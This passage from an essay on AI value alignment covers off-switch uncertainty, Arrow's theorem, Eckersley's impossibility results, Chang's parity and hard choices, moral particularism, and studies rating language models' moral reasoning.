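This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 40 or minus 60 to the people affected. Carrying out the plan is worth minus 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks a person who knows the plan's true value, she will approve the plan when it is good and reject it when it is bad, so asking is worth 20 on average. If the machine were sure the plan was worth 40, it would gain nothing by asking.

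The advantage depends on how reliable the person is. If she gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 5. At 40 per cent it is worth nothing, so the machine might as well drop the plan without asking her. The advantage also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. This is harmless if the machine has learned the right aim, but it can become confident in a wrong one if it never considered the right one as a possibility. A machine that assumes people care only about savings and jobs could study a board for years and work out precisely how the board trades one against the other, yet never learn that the board also cares about the river.

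Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence, as with the board that closed three plants in a panic. Even perfectly rational choices can fail to give the machine the information it needs. If someone always puts one aim first, her choices show that it outweighs everything she has compared it with, but not by how much. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds a similar problem in machines that should always accept being switched off, and suggests ranking the aims in strict order.

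Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, objects, more basically, that some human values have no numerical representation for a machine to learn. If he is right, more data won't help. Russell's proposal is still better than writing down a guess and telling the machine to maximise it, because it lets people correct some mistakes. A new civil servant trying to work out what her minister wants faces most of the same difficulties, and she too should ask before doing anything drastic.

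### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

The aims discussed so far belonged to one person, or to a group that already agreed on them. When the members of a group disagree, each can have a utility function without the group having one.

Suppose three directors rank the options for a plant as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Close | Shrink | Leave alone |
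| Ben | Shrink | Leave alone | Close |
| Clara | Leave alone | Close | Shrink |

Anna and Clara prefer closing the plant to shrinking it. Anna and Ben prefer shrinking it to leaving it alone. Ben and Clara prefer leaving it alone to closing it. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The chair can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. If the board first votes between closing and shrinking, closing wins and then loses to leaving the plant alone. If it first votes between shrinking and leaving the plant alone, shrinking wins and then loses to closing.

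This cycle can occur only if someone, like Clara, thinks a half-measure is worse than either extreme. It couldn't happen if the directors differed only in the value they put on a job. For instance, if they valued a job at 20,000, 60,000 and 120,000, shrinking would beat each of the other options by two votes to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose at least two voters each rank at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of their rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. How the group ranks X and Y should depend only on how its members rank those two. No single person's preferences should always prevail. No rule can meet all these requirements, whether it is used in a committee, an election or a machine.

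One way to avoid this problem is to use more information than rankings. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, partly because the theorem assumes that we can't compare different people's preferences. People could rate how strongly they feel about each option, and a machine could add up these utilities. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each give 1 to their first choice and 0 to their last. Anna gives her second choice 0.6, and the other two give theirs 0.5. Shrinking wins with 1.6, and the other two options get 1.5 each. But if Clara's numbers count double because she lives in the town, leaving the plant alone wins with 2.5.

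The directors' choices don't determine which scale is right, because doubling all of one person's utilities fits her choices equally well. Somebody has to decide how much each person's preferences count. A machine can add the utilities, but it needs that value judgement first, as does a chairman who tries to balance his colleagues' wishes in his head.

### Eckersley's argument from ethics

Eckersley is more worried about a different group of theorems, which concern what makes one population better than another. These apply even to a single person who knows everyone's wellbeing exactly. The simplest one he discusses, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that most people find attractive. Some invented numbers show how they conflict:

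1. Start with 1,000 people whose wellbeing is 100. Raise them all to 101 and add 100,000 people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. This doesn't make things worse, because the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living.
2. Now put all 101,000 people at 2. This is at least as good, because the population is equal and its total wellbeing has risen slightly, from 201,000 to 202,000.
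3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. But 1,000 people with excellent lives are surely at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original 1,000 people, but the fourth implies that it isn't. Any complete and transitive ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one of the principles, and so must any utility function.

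A utility function can still exist. Adding up everyone's wellbeing, for example, gives a consistent one that violates only the fourth principle, and some philosophers accept that violation. Eckersley replies that people agree so little about which principle to give up that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine that makes high-stakes decisions. Learning from people doesn't avoid the problem, because a machine that ends up with a complete ranking must still violate one of the principles.

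It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Closing a plant hardly changes who will exist, and neither do most decisions about medical treatment. Eckersley conjectures that similar theorems hold for other conflicting aims, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and notes that researchers have already proved some about fairness. He also argues that the tensions behind these theorems arise in small decisions made by bureaucracies.

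Eckersley thinks the best response is to make the machine's ranking of outcomes uncertain. The machine could treat some pairs of outcomes as having no definite ranking, or assign a 70 per cent chance that one is better than the other. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle have to stay uncertain. If only one were left open, the others would settle it, because if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

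A machine with an uncertain objective could wait, choose at random, look for an option that is clearly better or ask a person, but Eckersley doesn't think any of these is ideal. The theorems apply to people too, and he expects human supervisors who answer one comparison at a time to contradict themselves in the same way. But a person who notices that her principles have led to a terrible outcome can set one of them aside for that case, whereas a machine with a fixed utility function will follow it whatever the outcome.

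## Choices in which neither option is better

Eckersley wanted machines to leave some comparisons open because people disagree about the principles that would settle them. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some comparisons stay open even for a person who is sure of all their principles. If Chang is right, sensible people regularly violate completeness, the utility theorem's condition that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

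### The small-improvement argument

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between leaving to fight with the Free French and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son. He couldn't say that either option was better. It is tempting to conclude that they were equally good, but there is a way to check. Suppose the Free French offer him a slightly more useful post than he expected:

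1. Fighting is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Fighting in the more useful post is better than fighting in the original one.
3. Fighting in the more useful post is still not better than staying.
4. If fighting and staying were equally good, anything better than fighting would also be better than staying. Step 3 denies this, so they are not equally good.
5. So neither option is better, and they are not equally good either.

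Weights behave differently, because adding a coin to one of two balanced bags tips the scale. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974.

Chang says that such options are *on a par*. When one option is better than another, the difference in value has a size and favours one side. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither side. She expects this of options that are very different in kind but similar in overall value. For example, a teacher might give a B to an original essay that is badly developed and another B to a solid essay that only repeats the lectures. The teacher may think neither is better, but wouldn't call them equally good, because making the first slightly tidier still wouldn't make it better than the second.

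### Commitment and coin tosses

Sartre thought that no reasons or values favoured either option until the student chose. Chang thinks that facts about the war and about his mother gave him good reasons on both sides, but that these reasons were on a par and couldn't settle the matter. He could settle it by committing himself to something, such as his mother's needs, as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause. The commitment would give him a new reason to stay, and might make staying what he had most reason to do. Another student in the same position could commit himself to the fight and be just as rational. Chang thinks that people partly make themselves who they are through such choices.

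Chang (2024) says in *Human in the Loop!* that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, people may always toss a coin when they are uncertain, when the options are not comparable or when it is vague which they should choose, but may never do so when the options are on a par.

This is hard to reconcile with her view that people can rationally *drift* into an option, for instance by going to law school because it is the path of least resistance. A drifter doesn't stand behind his choice any more than someone who tosses a coin does. People's dislike of coin tosses isn't good evidence of parity either. UC San Diego's *When the Stakes Are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?* describes a study in which researchers asked members of the public what should happen when highly accurate models disagree about whether to approve an application. The participants opposed deciding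 at random, although this looks like a case of uncertainty, where Chang would allow a random choice.

### Ignorance, vagueness and incomparability

Other philosophers accept that the student is stuck but explain it differently. Perhaps one option is better, or they are equally good, and he can't tell which. In that case he isn't entitled to assert steps 1 and 3, and the argument fails without them. He should say only that he doesn't know whether fighting is better than staying.

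Chang answers with cases in which the chooser can hardly be wrong. Someone who has just tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to her now. She may find that neither tastes better, and that adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet. The same could be true of a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) adds that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could forecast exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This rules out ignorance of the facts as the explanation, but not ignorance of how much each fact matters. A moral realist could think the student lacks that knowledge, though Wang notes that few philosophers take this view.

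John Broome and others think such choices are hard because "better" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and it may be neither true nor false that a man near the border is bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that fighting is better than staying. Chang objects that the student could then make "better" more precise in whichever way he liked, and the choice would no longer be hard. But people often take great care over a serious decision even when they suspect that the last step is arbitrary.

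Joseph Raz and others hold that such options are incomparable. This is a stronger claim than saying they share no unit of measurement, because things without a common unit can still be compared. Everyone knows that a lifetime's achievement is worth more than a slice of pie, though no unit measures both. Chang replies that people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one side of a hard choice, and that they could have no basis for this if the options were incomparable.

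Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, also relies on a "chaining" argument. A disastrous career in skydiving is plainly worse than a good one in accounting, so the two are comparable. The skydiving career could be improved in small steps until it is good too. No single small step seems able to make a comparable pair incomparable, so the two good careers must also be comparable. Arguments by small steps are risky, though, because the same reasoning would imply that a man who loses all his hair one strand at a time never goes bald.

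On all of these explanations, the student prefers neither option, and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. In this sense the options are unranked for him, and a machine that shared his values would have to leave them unranked too.

### Goodman's argument that AI has a hard limit

Goodman argues that no AI system can do this. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces each result to a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the function can't represent two options that are unequal although neither is better. Goodman thinks Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's preferences from their behaviour doesn't help, because someone facing a hard choice may have no preference until she commits herself. The reasons she then creates are internal, so her behaviour doesn't reveal them.

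Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends people for jobs and has to treat two groups fairly. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 90 jobs, and 60 of the first group are qualified but only 30 of the second. If the algorithm picks the 90 qualified people, the first group gets twice as many jobs as the second. If it picks 45 from each group, at least 15 qualified people from the first group lose out to unqualified people from the second. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and several of the best known are usually incompatible. Goodman thinks that some of them are on a par, so only people can commit to one. He writes that handing such a choice to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

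But two definitions can be incompatible without being on a par. Most aims conflict in some cases, and people often know which they care about more. An employer hiring surgeons, for example, may think that picking the qualified people is clearly the better rule. To show that the definitions are on a par, Goodman needs cases in which people would still be torn after a small improvement on one side, and a proof that the definitions conflict doesn't provide such cases.

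### Wang on weighted sums and Pareto sets

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, distinguishes the problem of recognising a hard choice from the problem of resolving one. He presented his paper in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. His argument applies to any AI agent that optimises, which means finding the best option given its objectives.

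His example of a hard choice is how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers nationally gets them to the sickest patients and reduces differences between regions, but long journeys cost money and can damage the organ. Wang describes work by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital.

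The size of that penalty can decide who gets the liver. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 200 kilometres away, and another has an urgency of 35 and is 900 kilometres away. With a penalty of one point per 100 kilometres, they score 28 and 26, so the nearer patient gets the liver. With half a point, they score 29 and 30.5, so the farther patient gets it. Both policies rank every patient automatically and treat no case as hard, because whoever set the penalty has already decided how to trade urgency against distance. The same is true of any weighted sum.

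The alternative is a Pareto set, which contains every option that can't be improved on one aim without doing worse on another. Bertsimas and colleagues compared their policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, distance travelled and how sick the recipients were. They discarded the policies that did worse with no gain to make up for it, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

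A Pareto set doesn't identify the hard choices either. Suppose one policy prevents 500 more deaths a year than another but moves each liver one kilometre farther. Both can belong to the set, since each is better in one respect, but the choice between them is easy. Two policies that are equally good overall can also belong. The set shows that the aims conflict, but not whether the options are unranked. Wang rejects measures of a machine's uncertainty for a similar reason. A system that gives two options a 50 per cent probability each may lack information or may have rated them equally good.

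Wang also criticises Goodman and Chang for not saying which kinds of AI they mean, and for not explaining why a machine would need to recognise hard choices. People have let ordinary computer programs make decisions for decades without requiring this of them. Wang's own explanation is that AI agents are more general and work with less supervision. An agent's designers may be certain that no single exchange rate between efficiency and fairness is correct, but they have to pick one if the machine has a single objective.

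Wang also complains that neither of them deals with language models, though Goodman was writing before ChatGPT appeared. When asked about the student, a good language model will usually describe the choice as hard and explain what counts on each side. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, because he thinks the model is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting words and has no objectives of its own to weigh. He adds that studies treating models as decision-makers have not shown that the models can tell an unranked pair of options from an equally good pair.

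He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts the data would be good enough. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have been torn and then talked herself into it, and the booking looks the same in each case.

Wang is probably too pessimistic about testing. A tester can ask a model whether to close a plant or shrink it, ask again with slightly larger savings from closing, and then again with enormous ones. A model that leaves the options unranked should stay undecided after the first change and recommend closing after the second. The test distinguishes unranked options from equal ones and detects models whose answers don't depend on the savings. It can't show whether indecision reflects a judgement that there is no right answer or uncertainty about what the answer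 is, but it has the same limitation with people.

### Replacing one utility function with many

Goodman's argument and Wang's first problem both depend on the machine having a single ranking. If the board instead thinks a job may count for anything from 30,000 to 45,000, the machine can have a separate utility function for each figure in that range. It then ranks one option above another only if every function assigns the first a higher value.

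Closing the plant is better than shrinking it only if a job is worth less than 37,500. That figure lies inside the range, so some functions score closing higher, others score shrinking higher, and the machine leaves the two options unranked. If closing saved one million more, the threshold would rise to 38,750, which is still inside the range. The options would stay unranked, as the student's did when he was offered a better post. Closing would have to save more than 6 million extra before every function scored it higher.

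The third option, leaving the plant alone, shows the same pattern. Shrinking is better than leaving it alone at every figure in the range, but closing is better than leaving it alone only if a job is worth less than about 44,400. Closing is therefore unranked against both other options, even though shrinking is the better of those two. The machine can rule out leaving the plant alone and give the board the choice between closing and shrinking it.

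Wang proposes much the same remedy, an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights whose result counts only when all the models agree. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each rank the options in a different but permissible way. He hasn't tested it, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise think that algorithms can compare very different things if parity is one of the permitted results.

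So the limit on recognising hard choices applies to machines with a single objective, and designers can avoid it, but they still have to ask someone for the range, which is a value judgement too. The ends of the range are also more exact than most people's values. A board that allows 45,000 but rules out 45,001 probably couldn't justify drawing the line exactly there.

The range doesn't show why the functions disagree, and the reason can change what the machine should do. Suppose the board believes that a job has one correct value and that every figure in the range is equally likely. The average is 37,500, at which closing and shrinking are equally good, so an extra million in favour of closing should decide the choice. If the board instead thinks all the figures are acceptable, there is no correct value to estimate, and the extra million doesn't settle the choice.

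The range might also reflect disagreement among the directors, with some at 30,000 and others at 45,000. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when hard choices involve several groups, weighing the options becomes political because the groups differ in their interests and power. A machine that reported only "unranked" would hide that each director had a clear preference.

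### Resolving a choice by changing the objectives

Someone who recognises a hard choice still has to make it. Wang says that resolving one means forming a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. For example, the board might decide that it stands by the town and will no longer value a job at less than 40,000. Shrinking is then better at every value the board still accepts.

A machine could easily cut its own range in the same way, but Wang doesn't think an arbitrary cut resolves the choice. He thinks a machine would have to revise its objectives for itself, as people do, and that no known technology allows this. Some systems can modify their rewards, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. He presents this as the current state of the technology and doesn't try to prove it. He also isn't sure that anyone should want such a machine, since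 it may adopt priorities its owners would hate.

If closing and shrinking are on a par, neither is better, so a machine that chooses between them at random hasn't chosen the worse one. Parity therefore gives no reason to expect a machine's choice in a single case to be worse than the board's.

A series of random picks, however, can leave a machine with an option worse than one it gave up. Suppose it plans to shrink the plant, switches at random to closing it and then, before anyone has acted, switches at random to leaving it alone. Neither option was better in either switch, but the final plan is worse than the first at every figure in the range. The machine can prevent this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them, and a board that keeps changing its mind needs to do the same.

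Chang's main objection is about who makes the choice. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Cherwell, she compares AI to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, city and spouse. Even if none of the choices is bad, the child ends up living as the person the parents wanted. Predicting what the child would have chosen wouldn't solve this. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's view that a machine may predict how someone would commit but cannot make the commitment for them, and that its values and theirs will diverge if they never make it themselves. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) applies a similar argument to communities deciding what research to pursue. Such decisions get their authority from people's deliberation, so even an AI that chose correctly would bypass the process that makes the choice theirs.

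This is persuasive for careers and marriages, because part of the point of choosing them is to live a life of one's own. It is less clear that a board needs to discover its identity by deciding whether to close a plant. Some people would also be glad to be spared such choices. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome machine decisions that leave nobody responsible. Sartre's student might have been relieved if someone else had decided for him, but he might also have resented it for the rest of his life.

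### Chang's proposal and the Parity Model

Chang wants a machine to recognise hard choices and then "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang). Wang objects that this would often defeat the purpose of the machine. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to spread risk among the people on a road, and handing each one to a passenger would be dangerous. People can settle some hard trade-offs in advance, as with driving speeds. For instance, they can choose the distance penalty long before a liver arrives in the middle of the night.

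Even without time pressure, a machine could ask too often, because hard choices, by Chang's account, include which toaster to buy. The number of questions also depends on the range. With values from 30,000 to 45,000, the machine refers the plant to the board if closing saves between 24 and 36 million more than shrinking. With values from 20,000 to 60,000, it does so if closing saves between 16 and 48 million more. A wide range makes the machine less likely to settle something the board would have wanted to consider, but people who get constant requests may start approving them without much thought. Someone has to make a further value judgement about which hard choices are worth interrupting people for.

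The machine must also act on the answer. *RobotValues* (2026) tested AI models that plan the actions of household robots in situations where human values conflict. The models struggled to follow explicit instructions to put a value first when doing so went against their default preferences. A board could therefore commit itself to the town and still get a plan that put savings first.

Chang is trying to build what she proposes. She and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a one-year project, described in the University of Oxford's *The Parity Model*, that uses simplified "toy" models. One strand is a recruitment system that flags hard choices between candidates and prompts the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most. Another is a prototype app that uses a language model to help people work out whether a personal choice is hard, what is at stake and what they might commit to. Goodman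 is leading a separate, early-stage project on algorithms to identify hard choices facing senior military commanders in war games and in the field. Oxford's account gives aims and methods but no test results, so it does not yet show whether the recruitment system flags the right cases or helps committees decide better.

A useful trial would compare the cases the system flags with those that experienced recruiters find hard, and include small improvements to one candidate to check that neither the system nor the recruiters are treating the pair as equal. It would also need to follow what happens after a committee answers. The Oxford team intends each answer to shape the algorithm for later cases, but Chang holds that a commitment can be withdrawn at any time and doesn't bind anyone in the future. A board that committed to one town may feel differently about the next, and a machine that had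 narrowed the range of cases it flags after the first decision would no longer refer the choice to the board.

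## Can values be learned from cases without being stated as rules?

Chang's colleagues at Oxford hope that a recruitment system can learn from a committee's answers in particular cases. People learn a lot about values this way too. Children hear that one remark was unkind and another was fair long before anyone gives them a definition, and most never get one. Many philosophers think that nobody could teach good judgement by stating it, because it is not *codifiable*, meaning that no set of general principles captures it in full and settles every case. Some of them have concluded that machines can't have it, which was easier to defend when programmers had to write down every rule a machine followed.

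### Aristotle, McDowell and Dancy on principles

Aristotle thought that general advice about how to act, like general advice in medicine and navigation, holds only most of the time, so people have to look at the case in front of them. He wrote that anyone can get angry, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree, at the right time and for the right purpose. He called the ability to get this right practical wisdom. He observed that young people can be brilliant at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it takes experience of particular cases.

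Byers and Schleifer (2010), in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple argument: all cruelty is wrong, this is a case of cruelty, so this is wrong. Schoolchildren may all agree that cruelty is wrong, but that principle doesn't help them with the hard part, which is deciding whether a particular punishment was cruel.

John McDowell made the best-known modern case that a moral outlook can't be fully stated as rules in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that if someone wrote out her moral outlook as rules, however carefully, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. The reason may be that the rules never captured what she thought, rather than that she changed her mind. In his view, a kind person is sensitive to what a situation requires. She may notice at dinner that her friend is embarrassed and see that this matters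 most, but on another evening see that her friend needs to hear the truth even if it is embarrassing.

Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* holds that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. His main argument is that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, borrowing a book from a friend normally gives the borrower a reason to return it to him, but not if she learns that he stole it from the library.

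One response is to add the exception to the principle, so that people should return what they borrow unless the lender stole it. But if the friend regrets the theft and wants to return the book to its owner himself, she should give it to him after all. Particularists expect such exceptions never to end. Their opponents point out that a long list of exceptions can still be finite, so the fact that reasons depend on context doesn't prove that no complete principle exists, though it may explain why nobody has managed to write one down.

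### The problem of interpreting rules

Even a complete list of principles would need someone to apply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is continuing in the same way. His teacher can give him another rule explaining "add 2", but he could misunderstand that one too.

Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a machine can follow the wording of an instruction in a way we would never accept. If we tell it to make people happy, it might make them smile by paralysing their faces. We could forbid that, but other unwelcome interpretations would remain.

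Badea and Artus give the example of the flying wedge, a tactic from the early days of American football in which a team linked arms and charged down the field in a V in front of the ball carrier. The tactic broke no rule, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull and left little room for skill, which the rules had never mentioned. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules using values that the rules don't contain, and that people can't turn those values into more rules. They also think that misreading a rule becomes more dangerous as a machine gains power to affect the world. A chess program can do little harm with a strange interpretation, but a program that runs a hospital ward could do a lot.

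Part of the proposed remedy is to show a machine what we want instead of telling it. This helps to a limited extent, because examples need interpreting too. Wittgenstein's pupil had seen many examples, but the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" as well as they fit "add 2". Similarly, a machine that has seen a thousand fair dismissals could judge the next dismissal in countless ways that are consistent with them.

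People face the same problem and mostly overcome it, since nearly every pupil taught to add 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000. McDowell thought we continue in the same way because we share interests, feelings and a sense of which things are similar, and that no further rule explains our agreement. A machine that has learned from human examples may or may not continue as we do, and we can find out only by testing it on new cases.

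### From uncodifiable judgement to the limits of machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who objected that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, also had an earlier argument in the same paper, which starts from codifiability:

1. Deciding well about life and death takes moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. A machine can only follow a code.
4. So a machine cannot replicate moral judgement, and it will make moral mistakes that a good soldier would avoid.

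The argument uses "code" in two senses. In step 2 a code is a set of moral principles that a person could state and apply, but in step 3 it is a computer program, which can produce verdicts without containing any moral principles. A neural network, for example, uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output for each example with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Programmers write this algorithm, but nobody writes down the resulting function. Networks learned to recognise handwritten 7s this way, though nobody can state a rule that separates every 7 from every 1.

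Dancy's borrowed book is no obstacle to this. Let b be 1 if the woman borrowed the book from her friend, and s be 1 if he stole it. If she borrowed it, b − 2bs is 1 when he owned the book, which is a reason to return it to him, and −1 when he stole it, which is a reason not to. The formula is trivial even though the same fact counts in opposite directions. Real cases involve many more facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 1,048,576 combinations, too many for anyone to write a verdict for each. But a network can learn a function that covers them all from a much smaller sample, provided that the verdicts follow some pattern.

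Defenders of the argument could say that a network's weights are a code too, since they are a finite list that someone could print out. Step 2 would then have to mean that no program of any size could reproduce good judgement. People's failure to write down satisfactory principles is weak evidence for that claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with people's ability to judge with finite brains, unless brains do something that no program can.

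So a machine might still be able to compute judgement that nobody can codify. Whether training will find the right function is a separate question, and the nearest precedent is language. Byers and Schleifer held that judgement is beyond machines because it follows no algorithm. They were also convinced that programmers would never give computers our linguistic competence, because no computer has the experiences of a small child. Language models have since acquired much of that competence from text, even though speakers can't state all the rules of their own language. But people often disagree about what is right, while they mostly agree about which sentences are grammatical.

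*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from an ethicist's verdicts. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored each possible response against four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that reproduced all her verdicts. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the views of one. People had also told it which four duties to consider and how far each was at stake, so they had already done the noticing that McDowell thought was a large part of moral skill.

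### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people couldn't learn moral words at all if particularists were right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn to use "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply it to new cases, and agree with one another often enough to understand each other.
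3. They can do this only if right acts have something in common that the examples taught them to recognise.
4. This can't simply be that the acts are right, because that is what the learner is trying to work out. It must be some pattern in the other facts about them.
5. So there is a pattern that connects the facts with rightness, and some principle describes it.

If the argument works, it is encouraging for machine learning, because training a network is a way of finding patterns in facts. But it doesn't mean we could usefully write judgement down as rules. The pattern could be far too complicated for anyone to state, and people could follow it without knowing what it is, much as they recognise a friend's walk.

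Particularists have replied that people can learn from examples without finding a feature that all of them share. People learn what a game is from typical games and judge new ones by their resemblance to those, though the respects in which they resemble them differ each time. This reply weakens the conclusion about principles, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn values from cases, since networks can learn from resemblances too.

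A later paper by McDowell suggests an answer that would matter more for machines. Perhaps cruel acts do have something in common, but only someone who shares the concerns behind the word "cruel" can see what it is. An outsider who did not care about suffering or humiliation could memorise every act that people have called cruel and still not know whether they would call a new act cruel.

If language models have no concerns of their own, McDowell's answer implies that they should do well with familiar cases and go wrong with new ones. On Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view, they could learn to handle the new ones too. The test is imperfect because language models learn from text full of words such as "cruel" and "humiliating", rather than from neutral descriptions of behaviour. People who share the concerns wrote that text, so a defender of McDowell could say that a successful model's sensitivity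 derives from theirs.

### Blind ratings of moral explanations

One way to test a model's moral reasoning is to ask people which of two answers they prefer without telling them who wrote each. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each of ten transgressions, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, the researchers paired GPT-4's explanation of why the act was or wasn't wrong with one of the best from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. A representative sample of 286 American adults rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Once told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, the participants identified it more often than they would have by guessing.

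Hardly anyone doubts that armed robbery is wrong, so in cases like this one the test compared explanations more than verdicts. GPT-4's explanations were also longer, at 405 characters on average against 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the preference to style. (LLM is short for "large language model".)

In one of two studies, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, on harder questions and against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times. They recruited 900 people online to rate the advice from both. Scientific American reports that the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the study covered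 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance. In the other study, people also preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary participants, but by a small margin.

These ratings measure how persuasive the advice is and how well it agrees with the raters' views, so an adviser who says something true but unwelcome may lose to one who tells people what they already believe. The effect of style can be reduced, and *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) tried to do this by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample. But the ratings would still show only whose advice people liked better when rating it quickly online, not their considered attitude towards it.

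### Noticing what matters

If McDowell is right, a good test should make it hard to notice what matters. Published dilemmas usually make it easy by leaving out irrelevant details, using words like "steal" and "lie", and ending with a request for a choice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore ran one experiment with 12 published dilemmas and another with 12 new ones, which left out morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

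Six language models and members of the public answered the same five questions about each dilemma: which features matter, how much each matters, why it matters, what to conclude overall, and what else one would need to know. Then 590 people in the first experiment and 586 in the second compared pairs of answers. From their choices the researchers calculated a score, β, for each source of answers, with the public's score set at 0. The chance that raters prefer source 1 to source 2 is then

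1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁ − β₂)))

On the published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and four did better at picking out what mattered. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on this, meaning raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. On the new dilemmas, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning raters would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time, down from about 53 per cent. Yet no model was significantly worse than the public at explaining why the features it chose mattered or at drawing a conclusion from them.

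McDowell might have predicted this result, but it is limited evidence for his view. The new dilemmas were both unfamiliar and more cluttered, and either difference could explain the drop. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also compared the models with the best human answer to each dilemma rather than a typical one. Professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than the public, perhaps because they are no better at this, or because raters without philosophical training don't recognise their better answers.

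A later study by some of the same researchers was more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then asked again after adding irrelevant stories, details or chat histories. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. On a similarity measure where identical lists score 1, each model's lists with and without the additions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

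This measures whether a model keeps identifying the same features when someone tries to distract it, not whether those features are the right ones, and no people took the test for comparison. Kilov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model giving the same bland list every time would look perfectly stable. The score can also stay high despite a serious omission, because it averages over all the features on a list. If nine features out of ten match at 0.9 and the best match for the tenth is 0.6, the average is still 0.87, even if the tenth feature was the patient's refusal of consent.

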